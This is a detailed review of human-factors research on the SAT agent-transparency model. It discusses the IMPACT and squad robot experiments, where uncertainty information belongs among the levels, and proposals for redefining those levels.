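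Participants again chose between the agent's recommended Plan A and its alternative, Plan B, in a task that Cha and colleagues describe in more detail. The vehicles were protecting a coastal military base. During each two-minute planning trial, participants received news that the agent didn't have, such as updates on the weather, the sea or the condition of a road. In three out of eight trials, this news made Plan B the better choice.

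The experiment had three transparency conditions. One showed Level 1 and Level 2 information, another added Level 3 projections, and the third added both projections and uncertainty information. The researchers separated projections from uncertainty because the earlier IMPACT experiment had not. No condition showed Level 1 information alone, so the experiment could not show what the agent's reasons contributed.

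The screen had two maps, a graphic called "Projected Plan Success", and a panel of text. The next table combines Cha and colleagues' description of the screen with sample statements from Bhaskara's review.

| Part of the screen | Reasoning, in all conditions | Projections, added next | Uncertainty, added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan maps | Larger icons for faster vehicles | An icon showing each vehicle's time from its goal | Fainter vehicles where capabilities or times are uncertain |
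| Projected Plan Success | Four factors, with the most heavily weighted on the left and widest | A circle for each plan on each factor's scale | Hollow circles in place of solid ones |
| Text | "Hawk is the fastest UAV" | Hawk should arrive the quickest | The length of the search is uncertain; the agent assumes that it will be short |

The four factors were time, fuel endurance, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Their order and width showed the agent's weights, so a graphic titled as a projection carried much of the reasoning in the condition meant to exclude projections. The misleading title matters more because the reasoning and the projections were only partly separate in content.

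The text shows most clearly how hard it is to separate reasoning from projected outcomes. "Hawk is the fastest UAV" describes a vehicle's capability, while the statement that Hawk should arrive the quickest is a forecast. The fastest aircraft may not arrive first if it has the furthest to fly. But speed is a reason for choosing Hawk mainly because it suggests an early arrival, so a participant who read the first statement could guess much of the second.

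A less obvious problem is that the circles showed how acceptable each plan was on a given factor, with higher circles for better plans. In the convoy example, "55 minutes" is a forecast, but judging 55 minutes acceptable is an evaluation of that forecast, and evaluation is part of how the agent chooses. Suppose the graphic gives time the most weight and coverage the next most. Without the circles, a participant knows the agent's priorities but must work out from the text and icons which plan serves them better. With the circles, she can see that Plan A is better on time and worse on coverage, so she can follow the agent's ranking more completely. If her decisions improve, the cause may be that she knows what to expect or that she now has all of the agent's reasoning. This objection is an inference from the design, and the experiment could not rule it out.

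The results favoured the fullest display, at least for decision quality. Stowers and colleagues found that performance and reliance on key parts of the interface rose when the display showed uncertainty, although usability appeared to fall. Bhaskara reports that proper use was lowest with Levels 1 and 2 and highest with the uncertainty condition, but notes that the 2016 paper didn't give statistics for this difference. Cha and colleagues treat the better performance when uncertainty was shown as the experiment's main finding.

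Statements of uncertainty would help in this task because the agent's mistakes came from missing information, which the participant often had. If the agent's message listed the condition of a road near the east gate as unknown, and an intelligence report showed that the road was blocked, the participant knew which assumption had failed. Such a statement identifies a weak point in both the agent's reasoning and its forecast.

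Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that operators made better decisions, but their trust did not increase further when uncertainty was added to the interface. This is not a problem if the aim is calibrated trust, because an agent that is wrong in three out of eight trials does not warrant much more trust.

These results do not isolate the effect of projections. That would require comparing the display with Levels 1 and 2 to the one that added projections without uncertainty. But the main finding concerns the fullest display, which added both projections and uncertainty to Levels 1 and 2. It is therefore weak evidence that Level 3 forecasts, as distinct from the agent's reasons, improved decisions.

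The 2020 article sorts the information differently. It describes a basic condition that showed a map of vehicle locations and proposed routes, a second that added an explanation of the agent's reasoning, and a third that added the uncertainties in the plans. Stowers and colleagues found better performance and trust calibration in the high-transparency conditions, with no significant increase in perceived workload. Participants took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

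This list has no separate condition for projections. The three conditions resemble those of the first IMPACT experiment, which also moved from a basic plan to reasons and then to uncertainty. But Bhaskara reports that transparency did not seem to affect response time in the first experiment, so the two sets of results differ. If the 2020 article instead describes the second experiment, it renames the conditions, and the one labelled "reasoning" may be the former projection condition. In either case, readers can't tell from the condition names what forecasts contributed.

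### When studies fill the levels differently

Suppose predicted travel times are the only information on a display that improves decisions. One team classifies them as reasons, adds them at Level 2, and finds that reasoning helps and that projections add nothing. Another team classifies them as projections and finds the opposite. A reviewer who compares the studies level by level will report a conflict, even though both teams found that travel times help.

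The two IMPACT experiments show part of this pattern. Cha and colleagues say that adding reasons improved performance in the first experiment, with minimal further effect from Level 3, and that the improvement in the second came with the fullest display. But Level 3 in the first experiment consisted of uncertainty information, such as a statement that nobody could be sure how fog would affect speed. In the second, it included arrival times and ratings of each plan. A reader who took "Level 3" to mean the same thing in both could easily conclude that projections matter in one version of the task and not in the other.

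That summary of the first experiment also holds only for proper use. Bhaskara says proper use rose by 11 per cent when participants were given reasons, and hardly any further when they were also given uncertainty information. The uncertainty information did help participants refuse bad advice.

The researchers redesigned the screen between the two experiments, so the different classifications can't explain every difference between them. Participants in the first compared the plans using pie charts placed one above the other, while those in the second saw both plans on the same scales. Cha and colleagues accept that the better graphics may have contributed to the results.

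The line between reasoning and projection is also unclear in the squad robot experiments. Boyce and colleagues divided 45 college students into three groups, each with a different display. The reasoning display marked map regions with hazards and affordances, such as enemy fire or easy terrain. A red ring meant that the area would hamper the robot's resources, so these "reasons" already contained a forecast. The Level 3 display added the robot's projected losses and the uncertainty of those projections. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group with Levels 1 and 2, and the groups did not differ significantly on questions about situation awareness.

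The follow-up was the squad robot experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, in which Level 2 was a single icon for the robot's main motive. The researchers separated projected outcomes from uncertainty, and both trust and situation awareness were higher with Levels 1, 2 and 3 than with displays that showed less. A level-by-level comparison suggests that projections cancelled a gain in trust in the first experiment and produced one in the second. A more cautious conclusion is that Levels 2 and 3 each held different information in the two experiments. Each participant in the follow-up also used all the displays, which makes small differences easier to detect than in an experiment with about 15 people per group.

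Cha and colleagues add that the motive icon in the follow-up did not show how the robot weighed its different goals. In the convoy example, the weight is the only part of the calculation that is purely reasoning. A study that omits it could therefore find little benefit from Level 2 even if operators would find an agent's reasons useful.

Misclassification biases the results of a cumulative design in a predictable direction. If a forecast appears at Level 2, any benefit it brings counts toward that level, and Level 3 has less to add. If part of the agent's reasoning appears only with the forecasts, as the ratings did in the second IMPACT experiment, any benefit from completing the explanation counts toward Level 3.

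Moving plans to Level 3, as Hildebrandt's summary would allow, could distort the results far more. In a task like IMPACT, participants in the lower conditions would have no recommendation to accept or refuse. Their decisions might improve greatly at Level 3 simply because the agent had told them its plan. An average "effect of Level 3" across these kinds of studies would combine the effects of an arrival time, a fainter icon and a proposed route, so a designer couldn't use it to decide which of them to display.

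## Whether uncertainty belongs to projection or to every level

A faint vehicle icon on a map could mean that the vehicle may arrive late, that nobody knows how well it will perform in fog, or that the agent doesn't know where the vehicle is. The SAT model covers the possible late arrival, because its definition of Level 3 includes uncertainty about the agent's projections. The other two doubts have no obvious place in the model, because the vehicle's position is a fact about the present, its performance in fog is an assumption behind the plan, and the definitions of Levels 1 and 2 don't mention uncertainty.

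### The authors' case for Level 3

Chen and colleagues discuss uncertainty in terms of prediction, pointing out that outcomes in complex settings are seldom certain, so an operator comparing plans has to weigh how unsure each result is as well as how good it looks. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues later stated explicitly that Level 3 covers uncertainty because projections depend on many factors whose outcomes the agent may not know precisely.

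This makes sense for many decisions. The supply robot may lack accurate estimates of how wet the wooded track is or how much its load will slow it down, but the operator only wants to know whether the ammunition will arrive in time. A forecast of 30 to 50 minutes combines these uncertainties into one range that she can compare with the squad's needs.

Keeping uncertainty in the forecast also guards against double counting, although neither paper makes this argument. If a display shows an 80% chance of success beside an 80% chance that a bridge on the route is standing, an operator may multiply the two and get 64%, even though the agent already accounted for the bridge in the first figure. Chen and colleagues review research in which even well-educated people misjudged probabilities, so designers should take this risk seriously.

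In 2019, Cha and colleagues defended placing uncertainty at Level 3 by citing evidence that operators perform better when they have uncertainty information. They argue that people who know an agent's constraints as well as its predicted outcomes can anticipate problems and adopt more flexible strategies. This is a good reason to display uncertainty, but not to put it at Level 3, and under the model an agent's constraints are Level 2 information.

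### Doubts about the present and about the agent's model

An agent can be unsure what it is seeing (Level 1), whether its rule or model fits the situation (Level 2), and what will happen next (Level 3). The supply robot's camera may pick up a dark patch that could be water or shadow, its formula for motor temperature may come from trials on dry ground, and the squad may move before the robot arrives. This division is an inference from the definitions of the levels, not a published critic's argument.

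Uncertainty about a robot's current state can vary independently of uncertainty about its future state. If the robot can't determine which of two parallel tracks it is on, but both lead to the rally point in 40 minutes, its arrival time can be almost certain even though its position is very uncertain. A display that showed uncertainty only in the forecast would not reveal the uncertainty about position, and an operator using it might well send a mechanic to the wrong track.

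Some agents make no forecast that a designer could attach the uncertainty to. A robot that follows the rule "in daylight, never cross open ground" may be unsure whether a field with scattered trees counts as open. Similarly, when the squad robot mistook soldiers crawling under an obstacle for soldiers taking cover, it was wrong about what they were doing at that moment. A mark showing that it was unsure of its interpretation would have given the operator a reason to check.

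A defender of the 2014 definition could answer that it covers "any uncertainty associated with" the projections, including doubt about a bridge or a sensor when a forecast depends on it. This broad reading brings most doubts about the present into Level 3, though not the doubt about the parallel tracks. But it makes the definition less useful to a designer. She could satisfy it with a single probability of success or with a list of every doubtful input, and these displays would support very different decisions.

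### How the 2014 report sorts doubtful information

Chen and colleagues' own examples also place uncertainty at Level 2. They say that the squad robot's Level 2 display should tell the operator what information the robot is missing, such as when it plans to cross an area but lacks information about where it could shelter from enemy fire. The display has a class of icons for such "needs", alongside those for hazards and affordances. A blue icon with a cell tower, for instance, means that the robot needs more information about signal strength. Chen and colleagues therefore treat gaps in the robot's information about its surroundings as part of its reasoning.

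Weather reports cross the levels in the opposite direction. In the IMPACT example, they appear at Level 1 as part of the system's status. At Level 3, Chen and colleagues warn that a very old weather report may no longer be accurate, which could make some plans outdated. Because the report and the doubt about its accuracy are at different levels, an operator who looked only at the Level 1 display could mistake an old report for a current one.

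They recommend showing such doubts in a list that colour-codes the reliability of the factors the agent used to make its plan. They say these are the same factors they discussed under Level 2. The colours therefore appear at Level 3 but qualify the agent's reasons.

The RoboLeader researchers, by contrast, classed the age of a report as part of the agent's reasoning, which is Level 2. It belongs to Level 3 in the 2014 document, which came from the same research group.

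### A bridge that may be down

Where a display shows uncertainty matters because it affects which decisions the operator can make, as a worked example shows.

An agent has to choose between two routes for a convoy. Route A crosses a bridge, and the agent puts the chance that the bridge is standing at 80%. If it is, the trip succeeds 95% of the time. If it isn't, the convoy has to ford the river, and the trip succeeds only 20% of the time. The overall chance of success is:

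0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80

Route B has no doubtful bridge and also succeeds 80% of the time, so a display that gives only each plan's probability of success shows a tie.

But a drone could fly ahead of the convoy and look at the bridge. By then the convoy would be too far along to switch to route B, but it could still take a detour that succeeds 70% of the time. The table shows what scouting would change.

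| Plan | If the bridge stands (80%) | If the bridge is down (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A without scouting | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Route A with scouting | 95% | 70%, by the detour | 90% |
| Route B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Scouting the bridge lifts route A to 90% and does nothing for route B, so an operator with a drone to spare should choose route A. The gain comes entirely from the cases in which the bridge is down:

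gain from scouting = 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.10

She can't work this out from the two 80% figures. A range such as "20% to 95%" for route A would help a little, because it would show that route A is more uncertain than route B. But she still wouldn't know that the uncertainty comes from a bridge or that a drone could resolve it.

A defender of Level 3 could put two conditional forecasts on the display, 95% if the bridge stands and 20% if it doesn't. These are projections, and they show that the bridge is the problem. But to judge whether scouting is worthwhile, the operator also needs to know that there is an 80% chance the bridge is standing now. That figure expresses uncertainty about the present, whatever level the designer assigns it to.

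The same information would help an operator who had no drone but had heard from a patrol. If the patrol crossed the bridge an hour ago, she can raise her estimate of route A's chance of success to about 95%. If the patrol found the bridge destroyed and there is no detour, her estimate falls to 20% and she should refuse the plan. With only the overall figure, she wouldn't know whether the agent had already accounted for the patrol's report.

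The formula also suggests which doubts a display can leave out. If the detour were no better than the ford, scouting would gain nothing. If rain would lower the chance of success only from 81% to 79%, the operator would rarely have reason to check for rain. Marking every doubtful input would make the doubt about the bridge harder to notice.

### The first IMPACT experiment

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* reports an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which participants were in a similar position to the operator with news from a patrol. Before choosing between the agent's two plans, they received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant to the mission. As in the second IMPACT experiment, the news made the agent's second choice the better plan in three out of eight trials.

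Every participant used all three displays. The simplest gave the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, including a pie chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making a wedge or a vehicle icon translucent and explaining the doubt in a line of text, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The next table uses the results in Bhaskara's review. The figures for the basic plan come from subtracting the increases Bhaskara reports. The last column weights the two kinds of trial by how often they occurred.

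| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Reasons added | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Uncertainty added | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Adding the reasons helped about equally with good and bad proposals, but about four-fifths of the improvement from uncertainty information came from catching the agent's mistakes. The small rise in proper use (accepting good proposals) was not statistically significant.

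Participants rejected more bad proposals without rejecting more good ones, as they should have if they had simply become warier of everything the agent proposed. Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues use to classify operators' decisions, can separate wariness from skill. Its measure of sensitivity is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong proposals equally often, and rises as the person gets better at telling them apart. Calculated from the averages in the table, sensitivity was roughly 0.8 with the basic plan, 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty. Averages across participants give only approximate values, but the increase suggests that people got better at judging which proposals were wrong.

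Bhaskara reports that participants also trusted the agent's decisions more with the uncertainty display than with the basic plan. Their trust in its analysis of information didn't change, as the researchers had expected, because the supporting information was always accurate. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that when an agent shows its uncertainty, people can come to trust its ability to identify its own limits.

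These results are the best evidence that uncertainty information helps people decide, and the condition that produced them was labeled "Level 3". But much of the uncertainty concerned the agent's reasons. The wedges represented the factors behind the recommendation, so a translucent wedge marked one of those factors as doubtful. The sentence about fog questioned an assumption about how fast a vehicle could go. This doubt affects the arrival time, but a participant could use the information without seeing an arrival time. If a weather message told her that the fog had lifted, she could stop worrying about that assumption.

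### The second squad robot experiment

Selkowitz and colleagues added projections and uncertainty in separate steps. The third of their four displays kept the Level 1 information and the icon for the robot's main motive, and added an icon for the predicted outcome and one to three red blocks for the expected use of resources. The fourth added uncertainty.

This display showed uncertainty about both projected outcomes and the robot's surroundings. A semi-opaque block meant that the robot might use more resources than it expected. For example, one solid block and one semi-opaque block meant that it would certainly use a little and might use a moderate amount. The display also surrounded hazard and event icons with coloured areas, or auras. When the robot wasn't sure exactly where a hazard was, the aura became larger and semi-opaque. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues list the hazard icons among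 the Level 1 information in this experiment.

The benefit from projections was modest. Differences between displays accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in comprehension scores and just under 10% of the variation in trust. Adding uncertainty didn't further improve situation awareness or trust, and it didn't increase workload.

The reviewers interpret this result differently. Bhaskara takes it as support for the view that too much information can be bad. Cha and colleagues write that the uncertainty information seemed to undo the gains from the other levels. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues conclude more cautiously that participants didn't need the extra detail for this task.

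The evidence better supports the cautious conclusion. The display with projections significantly outperformed the simpler displays, while the display with uncertainty did not differ significantly from any of the others. These results don't show that adding uncertainty made the display worse. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report a slight fall in trust when the display added uncertainty, but it wasn't significant either.

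The task also gave participants little opportunity to benefit, because they couldn't reroute the robot or ask it to take a second look at a hazard. Similarly, in the bridge example, knowing about the bridge changes nothing if there is no drone and no other route. The SAGAT queries also may not have tested whether participants noticed that the robot was unsure of a hazard's location. Because the semi-opaque blocks and the auras appeared together, the experiment can't show whether uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about surroundings had different effects.

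### What "Level 3" contained in each experiment

The conditions labelled "Levels 1, 2 and 3" differed in whether they showed uncertainty and in what the agent was unsure of. The next table includes the earlier squad robot experiment by Boyce and colleagues and uses descriptions of the displays from Bhaskara and from Cha and colleagues.

| Experiment | Condition | What it added | What the agent was unsure of |
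|---|---|---|---|
| Squad robot, first | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Projected losses and uncertainty together | The losses, and the hazards that served as its reasons |
| IMPACT, first | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Uncertainty | Factors behind its recommendation, such as speed in fog |
| Squad robot, second | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Projected outcomes | Not shown |
| Squad robot, second | Levels 1, 2 and 3, with uncertainty | Uncertainty | The use of resources, and the location of hazards |

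Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say the first IMPACT condition showed projection information that included uncertainty. Bhaskara mentions only uncertainty when describing the display. Either way, the condition combined uncertainty about the agent's premises with any information it showed about outcomes.

Uncertainty about hazards also applied to different levels in different experiments. In Boyce and colleagues' experiment, the rings that marked hazards on the map were Level 2 information, and a semi-opaque ring meant that the robot was unsure about the hazard. In the second squad robot experiment, hazards were Level 1 information. Both experiments showed much the same uncertainty, first about a reason and then about a perception. The researchers included it in Level 3 in one experiment and gave it a separate condition in the other.

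Uncertainty information helped in the first IMPACT experiment but not in the second squad robot experiment. The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation. The second IMPACT experiment supports it, because participants again had to accept or refuse a plan, and they again made the best decisions with the display that included uncertainty.

### Experiments on doubtful inputs

Several other experiments showed people how unsure a system was about its sensors or surroundings. Most found a benefit even without a forecast of what would happen next.

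A 2013 air traffic control study by Bass, Baumgart and Shepley comes closest to comparing the two placements. Chen and colleagues report that the researchers tried several additions to a display of aircraft status and automated predictions. One used colours and symbols to show the noise in the information about an aircraft's speed and heading, as a mean and a standard deviation. This worked better than giving the system's probability estimate, either alone or with the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

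Helldin and colleagues studied people identifying targets with an automated classifier. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors led to more correct classifications and greater trust, but also made people slower and increased their workload. A target's identity is a fact about the present, so the information was useful without any projection. Yet Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite this study and the one by Bass and colleagues to support assigning uncertainty to Level 3.

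Cha and colleagues describe two further studies of identification. Riveiro and colleagues built a display for identifying airborne threats, with red circles for uncertainty about position and a yellow line whose thickness showed uncertainty in the sensor data. Participants who had these marks needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. In an earlier study by Finger and Bisantz, participants judged whether icons represented hostile or friendly objects. The display blurred an icon when its identification was uncertain, and participants did better with blurred icons alone than with blurred icons and numerical probabilities. Both displays showed the uncertainty on the object itself, so operators did not have to match a separate confidence figure to the object.

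Rovira and colleagues used coloured labels to show how reliable the information behind a planning aid was. Green marked a fully reliable source, yellow a partly reliable one, and red a source that had deteriorated, perhaps because of poor sensor conditions or old data. Chen and colleagues report that when the task was demanding, performance dropped less for people with these labels than for people with the planning aid alone. They base their recommendation to colour-code the agent's factors at Level 3 on this study, although it tested uncertainty about the agent's inputs.

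Showing input uncertainty does not always help. Wright and colleagues found that operators who had little information of their own accepted the RoboLeader agent's advice less uncritically when it gave a reason for changing route. When the message also gave the age of the report behind the reason, they accepted the advice about as uncritically as when it gave no reason, and reported more trust than with the reason alone.

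The age of a report matters because fog can lift, but a message such as "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour" doesn't indicate how likely it is that the fog has lifted. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues note that the age was ambiguous and may have been hard to interpret. An operator could take it as a warning that the information was old or as reassurance that it was fairly recent. The result is evidence against giving operators raw clues and leaving them to work out the uncertainty. It is less informative about displays that state the uncertainty outright, such as "the fog may have lifted".

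Another weakness of an overall statement of confidence is that low confidence can lead people to reject right advice as well as wrong advice. Tatasciore (2024) tested information about an automated system's confidence together with greater transparency. Transparency led to more accurate use of the automation, faster correct decisions and lower perceived workload, but confidence information had no net effect. When confidence was low, people rejected more wrong advice than when it was high, but they also accepted less of the right advice, decided more slowly and felt a heavier workload. Greater transparency didn't change this pattern.

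Low confidence seems to have made people warier without helping them see which advice was wrong. In the first IMPACT experiment, by contrast, uncertainty information increased correct rejections without reducing proper use. This may be because the IMPACT display named the source of the doubt, so participants could check it against their messages. The tasks and displays also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove this explanation. But the explanation fits the bridge example, in which a low confidence figure doesn't help the operator until she knows that the bridge is the cause.

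### Which uncertainty to show for which task

On balance, the evidence favours allowing uncertainty at every level. Showing uncertainty about the present helped in identification experiments, and showing uncertainty about the agent's reasons helped in the first IMPACT experiment. The 2014 report's own examples require both kinds of uncertainty. The support is indirect, because none of the experiments compared showing the same uncertainty beside the input with showing it only in the forecast. A revised model could include uncertainty in each level's definition or treat it as a separate dimension.

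The case is strongest when an operator has information that the agent lacks, or can get more before she decides. She needs to know which input is doubtful, how likely it is to be wrong and how much the result depends on it. For the bridge, a display could show the 80% chance that it is standing and the two conditional forecasts, with a note that the overall 80% chance of success already takes them into account, to avoid double counting.

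In identification tasks, the operator has to resolve uncertainty about the present, so the uncertainty mark belongs on the object being identified. Placing uncertainty at the projection level would leave the operator without that mark until the agent made a forecast. The extra time and workload that Helldin and colleagues found could still outweigh the benefit of showing uncertainty when a wrong identification has minor consequences and a late one is dangerous.

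Uncertainty belongs at Level 3 when the operator must choose quickly between plans and can neither check the inputs nor change course later. If she has no drone, no patrol and no detour, routes A and B are equally good for a single trip, and she needs only the overall probabilities. Cha and colleagues also accept that uncertainty information may be of little use under severe time pressure.

The second squad robot experiment gives no reason to add uncertainty information at any level for someone who only monitors the robot. It could be useful if she were able to intervene. For example, she could use a large, faint aura around a hazard to decide where to point a camera before letting the robot go on.

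## Proposals for redefining the levels

A simple way to test a new definition is to give two people the same display, have them sort its contents by level without conferring, and count how often they agree. Some of the agreement will be luck, because two people who sorted at random into three equally likely levels would still agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

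kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 80% of the items, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.7. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A definition also has to remain useful to designers, who have only three SAT levels to remember. A scheme with 30 precisely defined categories might produce high inter-rater agreement, as measured by kappa, without helping designers build displays.

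### Sorting by the operator's question

The simplest fix is to define each level by the question it answers. In 2014, Chen and colleagues described Level 1 as the "what" and Level 2 as the "why", and Chen later summed up all three levels as questions. Using these questions to sort items into levels is a suggestion, not a published proposal.

The rule separates plans from predictions, but the fuel grid and the record of past performance still fit both "why" and "what next". The rule also adds an overlap, because Chen's first question begins with "what's going on", which could easily include fog on the road. Under the 2014 definition, fog that affects the route is a constraint and belongs to Level 2. None of the questions covers how sure the agent is.

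Two people would agree more often if they could attach several questions to one item. But an experimenter who wanted to show Level 2 without Level 3 would still have to decide whether to remove the fuel grid, and either choice would spoil the condition.

The questions take almost no effort to adopt, since older studies could keep their labels. But the questions clarify the model mainly for designers, who had the least trouble with it.

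### The two-way revision of 2018

In the Dynamic SAT model, their own revision of the SAT model, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the human a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions, through which she can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast. In their example, an agent has planned around three constraints, and the operator, who knows that one of them is unimportant, tells it to ignore that one and plan around the other two. If the supply robot were keeping to the woods for shelter, an operator who knew that the enemy had left could tell it to stop looking for cover.

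The revision partly clarifies the boundary between reasoning and projection by grouping performance history and likelihood of error with projections alone. They can still influence the agent's reasoning, because they feed back into it as the agent gains experience.

The revised model still has the larger overlap, between reasoning and forecasting. In this model, the agent selects a plan and then projects its outcome, but a planner that compares two routes has to forecast the results of both before it selects one. A defender could reasonably extend the model by having the agent run through the loop once for each route before it moves. That would make the forecasts part of the reasoning again, so two people sorting the display's contents into levels would be no more likely to agree.

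Uncertainty stays at Level 3. When the agent's reasoning changes, so do its projected outcome and the uncertainty attached to that outcome. However, the paper describes the fullest squad robot display as showing uncertainty about "the information it is presenting", and it ends by listing intent, reasoning and future plans along with "the uncertainties associated with them". Both phrases suggest that uncertainty can apply at any level, but the paper doesn't change its definition to match.

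Two-way communication might even make the third dispute, over the kind and amount of information, harder to settle. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues propose that it could prevent overload, because an operator can tell the agent what she needs to know. But in an experiment, participants who made different requests would see displays that differed in both the kind and the amount of information.

The revision leaves two of the disputes unchanged and barely affects the first. It was meant to make communication two-way, as *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* also notes. Its drawback is a larger model, which has to classify the human's goals, reasons and projections as well as the agent's.

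### A separate column for uncertainty

In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues came close to separating uncertainty from projection. They wrote that their work on the squad robot's Level 3 display focused on these two aspects, and they drew on different research for ways to show each. Later experiments added uncertainty in a separate condition, labelled "1+2+3+U".

The label "U" only partly separates uncertainty from the three levels. Uncertainty was always added after all three, as if it were a fourth level. A single "U" also does not show what the agent is uncertain about.

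A grid would fix this by giving each level two columns, one for what the agent reports and one for its uncertainty. The table shows the grid filled in for the supply robot. No published version of the SAT model uses this grid.

| Level | What the robot reports | How unsure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | It is on the wooded track, 800 metres from the stream | It may be on a parallel track 30 metres to the east |
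| Level 2 | It is avoiding the field because the rough ground could overheat its motors | Its formula for motor temperature comes from trials on dry ground |
| Level 3 | It will arrive in 40 minutes | Arrival could take from 30 to 50 minutes, depending mostly on the stream |

Each uncertainty is placed beside the information it concerns. Two people should usually agree on the column, because a statement about the robot's position looks different from a statement about how reliable that position is. They may still disagree on the row. If the display said that the field had a 60% chance of overheating the motors, one person could classify this as uncertainty about a reason (Level 2) and the other as uncertainty about a forecast (Level 3). The grid settles where to put uncertainty about the present but does not clarify the boundary between Levels 2 and 3.

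Hildebrandt's proposed air traffic system is a partial precedent. Every message between its software agents carries a confidence score, a source, a time and references to the evidence. The system must also monitor its own reliability, for instance by checking for old data or situations its designers have not validated. Hildebrandt makes this a separate requirement from projection, and wants the result to appear on the controller's display and make the system more cautious in its recommendations. These are software requirements rather than display categories, but they allow for uncertainty in any part of the agent's work. The four-step scheme in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* instead groups uncertainty with predictions of future events.

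Other researchers have added dimensions without changing the levels. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) compared two types of explanation, descriptive and prescriptive, as well as levels, and found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* separates what an agent conveys from when and how, and recommends more forthcoming, higher-level communication during planning or when uncertainty is high. In both approaches, a level alone isn't enough to describe a display. Uncertainty could be added as a dimension in the same way.

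The grid's main cost is the number of displays it allows. If every display includes Level 1, the original model allows four: Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, Levels 1 and 3, or all three. In the grid, Level 1 can appear with or without its uncertainty, and each of the other levels can be absent, present, or present with its uncertainty:

2 × 3 × 3 = 18 displays

An experiment with 20 people for each display would need 360 participants instead of 80. Most researchers would test only some of the displays, but they would have to justify leaving out the rest.

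Designers could also mistake the grid for an instruction to fill every cell. For most decisions, a good display would leave much of it blank. Chen and colleagues describe an icon by de Visser and colleagues that combines five sorts of evidence about risk, including disagreement about it, missing information and the quality of the evidence. Chen and colleagues warn that users would have to remember too many combinations, and that two versions of the icon might differ by one small detail.

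### Two kinds of forecast

A scheme that settles the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 needs a way to divide forecasts between them. *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* puts the agent's immediate inferences, such as how the weather might affect a drone's availability, at its second level and predictions about future events at its third. But an inference that fog will ground a drone this afternoon is also a prediction about a future event, and two people could easily disagree about which inferences are "immediate".

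A better division is between forecasts that compare options and forecasts about the plan the agent recommends. This is a suggestion, not a published scheme. Forecasts can be classified using only the display. A forecast is a comparison forecast if the display gives the same quantity for more than one option, or gives it for an option the agent rejected. Any other forecast about the recommended plan is a plan forecast.

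In the convoy example, the agent preferred route B, which takes 55 minutes, to route A, which takes 40 minutes but has a higher risk of ambush. If the display shows only "55 minutes", the operator knows what to expect from route B, but the figure doesn't help explain the choice. If it also shows 40 minutes for route A, she can see that the agent is accepting a 15-minute delay and look for what it gains in return. Under the rule, both figures are therefore comparison forecasts and belong with the agent's reasons. The same applies to the circles showing ratings for both plans in the second IMPACT experiment, although the experimenters added them as Level 3 projections.

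The proposed classification would split some explanations between two categories. Suppose the agent rules out further trips because the fuel will fall below the refuelling threshold. The refuelling rule is reasoning, but the fuel figure is a plan forecast if the display gives it only for the recommended plan. An operator needs both to understand the decision. The classification also doesn't depend on how she uses a figure, so the 40-minute forecast for route A remains a comparison forecast even if she overrules the agent and chooses that route.

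The figure "55 minutes" changes category when a designer adds a second route to the screen because the addition changes what the figure can explain. People can see whether the second route is there without knowing how the agent works or what the operator is thinking. Sorting the forecasts by whether the agent used them in its decision would reflect its reasoning more accurately, but only someone with access to its software could do it.

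The drawbacks of this proposal are that it adds a fourth category and no longer matches Endsley's three awareness levels one to one. Researchers would also have to reclassify some of the Level 3 information in older experiments, which could change the level to which they attribute a result.

### Sorting by subject, direction or time

Lyons published a scheme in 2013, a year before the SAT model, that sorts information by what it is about. Bhaskara describes its four categories for what a robot should tell a human:

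- **Intention:** why people built the robot, and how it goes about its purpose.
- **Task:** its current goals, progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors.
- **Analysis:** how it reaches decisions, including the reasons for its recommendations.
- **Environment:** how it senses its surroundings, and what it understands about them.

Two further categories cover the robot's information about teamwork, such as who is responsible for which task, and about the person's state, such as fatigue or distress.

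Lyons's categories help with some of the SAT model's problems. A robot's tendency to make errors belongs only under task, and current facts about the terrain can be categorized separately from the reasoning that uses them. Lyons also covered the human side years before the Dynamic SAT model did.

The supply robot's overheating warning still fits all three levels, because it concerns rough ground (environment), the limits of the motors (task) and the reason for choosing the track (analysis). One of Lyons's own examples also fits more than one level. He puts under analysis the fact that a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors, so that an operator who knows the sensors have failed can take over. But this is also a fact about how the robot senses its surroundings.

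Lyons's scheme has no category for forecasts. An arrival time might go under task, since it is closest to progress, and the chance of an ambush under environment. A designer using the list could leave out what will happen if the operator accepts the agent's proposal, which is perhaps the most useful information the SAT model prompts designers to show. These objections are inferences from Bhaskara's description, and Lyons did not design his scheme to settle disputes about the SAT levels.

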